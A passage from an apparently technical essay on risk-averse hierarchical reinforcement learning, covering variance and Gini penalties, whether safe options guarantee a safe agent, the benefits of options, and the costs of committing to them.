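| 1,000, in 1 of 1,000 | 1 | 999 | 1.00 | 10 |

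Only the variance clearly distinguishes a frequent small loss from a rare large one. With a weight of 1, the Gini penalty roughly doubles the mean loss in every row. A designer who fears a single catastrophe more than many small losses has a reason to prefer variance, or an average over a much smaller fraction of cases.

*Policy Newton methods for Distortion Riskmetrics* (2025) reports that Gini deviation gave a higher mean return than a rival measure, but also heavier tails. This is weak evidence about Gini penalties because, according to the paper's explanation, the algorithm learned to maximise the deviation. Neither this paper nor the two by Luo and colleagues tests agents with options.

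### Whether safe options make a safe agent

In the introduction to the 2021 version of Safe Option-Critic, Jain and colleagues justify building safety into options by arguing that if every part of a hierarchy respects the safety conditions, the entire hierarchy "would automatically be safe in behaviour".

Low variance within each option does not guarantee low variance in the agent's overall return. Suppose one option always returns 0 and another always returns 100. An agent that chooses between them with equal probability has a return variance of 2,500. By the law of total variance, this is the sum of the average variance within the options, which is 0, and the variance between their means, which is 2,500.

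Safe Option-Critic does not penalise the policy over options, although that policy is arguably part of the hierarchy, in which case a random choice between returns of 0 and 100 violates the condition. The return can vary even without that random choice. For example, a single option can collect a guaranteed 0 and then stop, with equal probability, in a cell worth 0 or a cell worth 100. The option's own reward is perfectly predictable, but the agent's return has a variance of 2,500.

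The total return can also be safe when some of its parts are risky. In Mannor and Tsitsiklis's example, the first reward is random, but the agent can choose the second to cancel the variation, so the total has zero variance.

The claim does hold for some definitions of safety, such as never entering a forbidden state. If no option ever enters one, no sequence of those options will either. This requires each option to be safe from every state in which it might start. An option that is safe when started on one side of a cliff may take the agent over the edge when started on the other, so the agent needs initiation sets, which option-critic lacks, to rule out dangerous starts.

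If each option is only probably safe, the risk of an accident grows with each one the agent runs. With a 1 per cent chance of an accident per option, an agent that runs 10 options in a row has a 9.6 per cent chance of at least one accident. A designer could keep the total below 5 per cent by limiting each of the 10 options to 0.5 per cent.

Variance also allows a guarantee of this kind, but the condition has to cover more than an option's own rewards. Suppose the agent chooses an option in state $s$, and the option runs for $N$ steps, collects a discounted reward $R^{(N)}$ and stops in state $S'$. The TD error over the whole option is

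$$\Delta = R^{(N)} + \gamma^N V(S') - V(s)$$

where $V(s)$ is the value before the agent chooses. The law of total variance then gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(G \mid s) = \mathrm{Var}(\Delta \mid s) + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma^{2N}\,\mathrm{Var}(G \mid S') \mid s\bigr]$$

If the variance of $\Delta$ is at most $v$ wherever the agent chooses an option, and every option lasts at least $d$ steps, it follows that

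$$\mathrm{Var}(G \mid s) \le \frac{v}{1-\gamma^{2d}}$$

This condition excludes both counterexamples unless $v$ is at least 2,500, because $\Delta$ includes the random choice between options and the value of the cell in which an option stops. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is about 50 times $v$ for single actions and 5.5 times $v$ for options that last at least 10 steps. Longer options give a stronger guarantee only if they don't also have a larger $v$, which they may, because noise has more time to accumulate.

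None of the algorithms for learning risk-averse options enforces this condition. Jain and Precup's 2019 penalty comes closest because it also covers the policy over options, but it does not set a limit.

### What options add to a risk-averse agent

A flat agent can use any of these objectives, and later work on variance penalties, including that of Luo and colleagues, doesn't use options. To justify their use, options therefore need to offer an advantage that a flat policy with the same objective lacks.

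One possible advantage of options is that the higher-level policy makes fewer choices, 1 instead of 12 on the long route. Klissarov and colleagues explain that this helps with planning, because a model that predicts the result of a whole option covers the same distance in fewer predictions, so fewer errors accumulate. An agent could predict the variance of an option's result in the same way. However, the risk-averse agents built on option-critic don't plan with such models, and they update their critics after every primitive action, so their estimates of risk gain little from having fewer choices.

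Options can also act as a simple memory, which matters more for a risk-averse agent than for one that maximises the mean. Suppose the agent passes through either a room with a reward of 1 or a room with no reward, each with probability 0.5. Both rooms lead to the same corridor, where the agent can collect another 1 or leave it. A flat policy that sees only the current state must act the same way in the corridor in both cases, so its total varies. An agent with options can start a "collect" option in the empty room or a "leave" option in the other, and continue it in the corridor, so its total is always 1. A flat agent that tracks its running total can do the same, so the advantage comes from memory rather than from options themselves.

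Options might also be easier to inspect. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a robot whose skills are "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor", which people can follow more easily than forces at its joints. They add that not every hierarchical method produces interpretable behaviour. The evidence from risk-averse agents is mixed. OC3 learned separate options for walking on slippery ground and jumping onto a block. In Safe Option-Critic's four-rooms experiment, however, no single option avoided the ice from every part of the grid, so a person could not tell whether the whole agent was safe by inspecting one option. None of these experiments tested whether people could use the options to predict or correct an agent's mistakes.

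Reuse is the benefit with the least direct evidence. In principle, a robot that has learned a low-risk way to open doors can use it in many buildings. Among the risk-averse agents, SARiCoS comes closest to demonstrating such reuse, because the losing and winning strikers used the same three soccer options. But Mankowitz and colleagues trained a new policy for each situation and did not test whether reusing options reduced training.

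Risk estimates are harder to reuse than options. In Jain and Precup's method, the variance stored for an option includes everything that happens after the option stops. In a new task with a different ending, that estimate is wrong even if the option behaves exactly as before. An agent would instead need to store the variance of the option's own rewards, the states in which it tends to stop, and how the rewards relate to the stopping state, and then combine these with the values in the new task.

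Options may have these benefits, but they can also keep an agent on a course of action after conditions have changed. A striker that starts a risky option while losing may no longer need the risk once it has scored, but under call-and-return execution it continues until the option stops. Klissarov and colleagues describe a robot with a fixed skill for opening doors. If a stuck door needs an unusual push, the skill may fail where a more flexible policy would succeed. They also note that single actions are always enough to represent a policy with the highest expected return, while a fixed set of options may not be able to represent one.

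In *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Jing (2026) calculated how much return an agent loses by committing to an option in a small grid with a reward of −1 per step. The table's rows show how they optimised the policy over options, and its columns show how the agent then used that policy.

| Optimised for | Expected return if each option runs to its end | Expected return if the agent chooses again at every step |
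|---|---|---|
| Running each option to its end | −12 | −11 |
| Choosing again at every step | −14 | −8 |

Letting the agent reconsider at every step saves one step with the original policy and four with a policy optimised for reconsidering. But that second policy does worse than the original if the agent has to commit to its options. Liu and Jing prove that, with two levels, choosing again at every step never lowers the expected return if the policy over options is already optimal for committed options. In their experiments with neural networks, reconsidering more often also brought gains. They suggest that agents should commit to options while exploring and reconsider at every step once trained.

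The theorem doesn't extend to a variance penalty. In the example with outcomes of 40 and 60, an agent that reconsiders in the second cell takes the 60, which lowers its score at the start from 40 to 30. Here, commitment keeps the agent on the plan that was best at the start.
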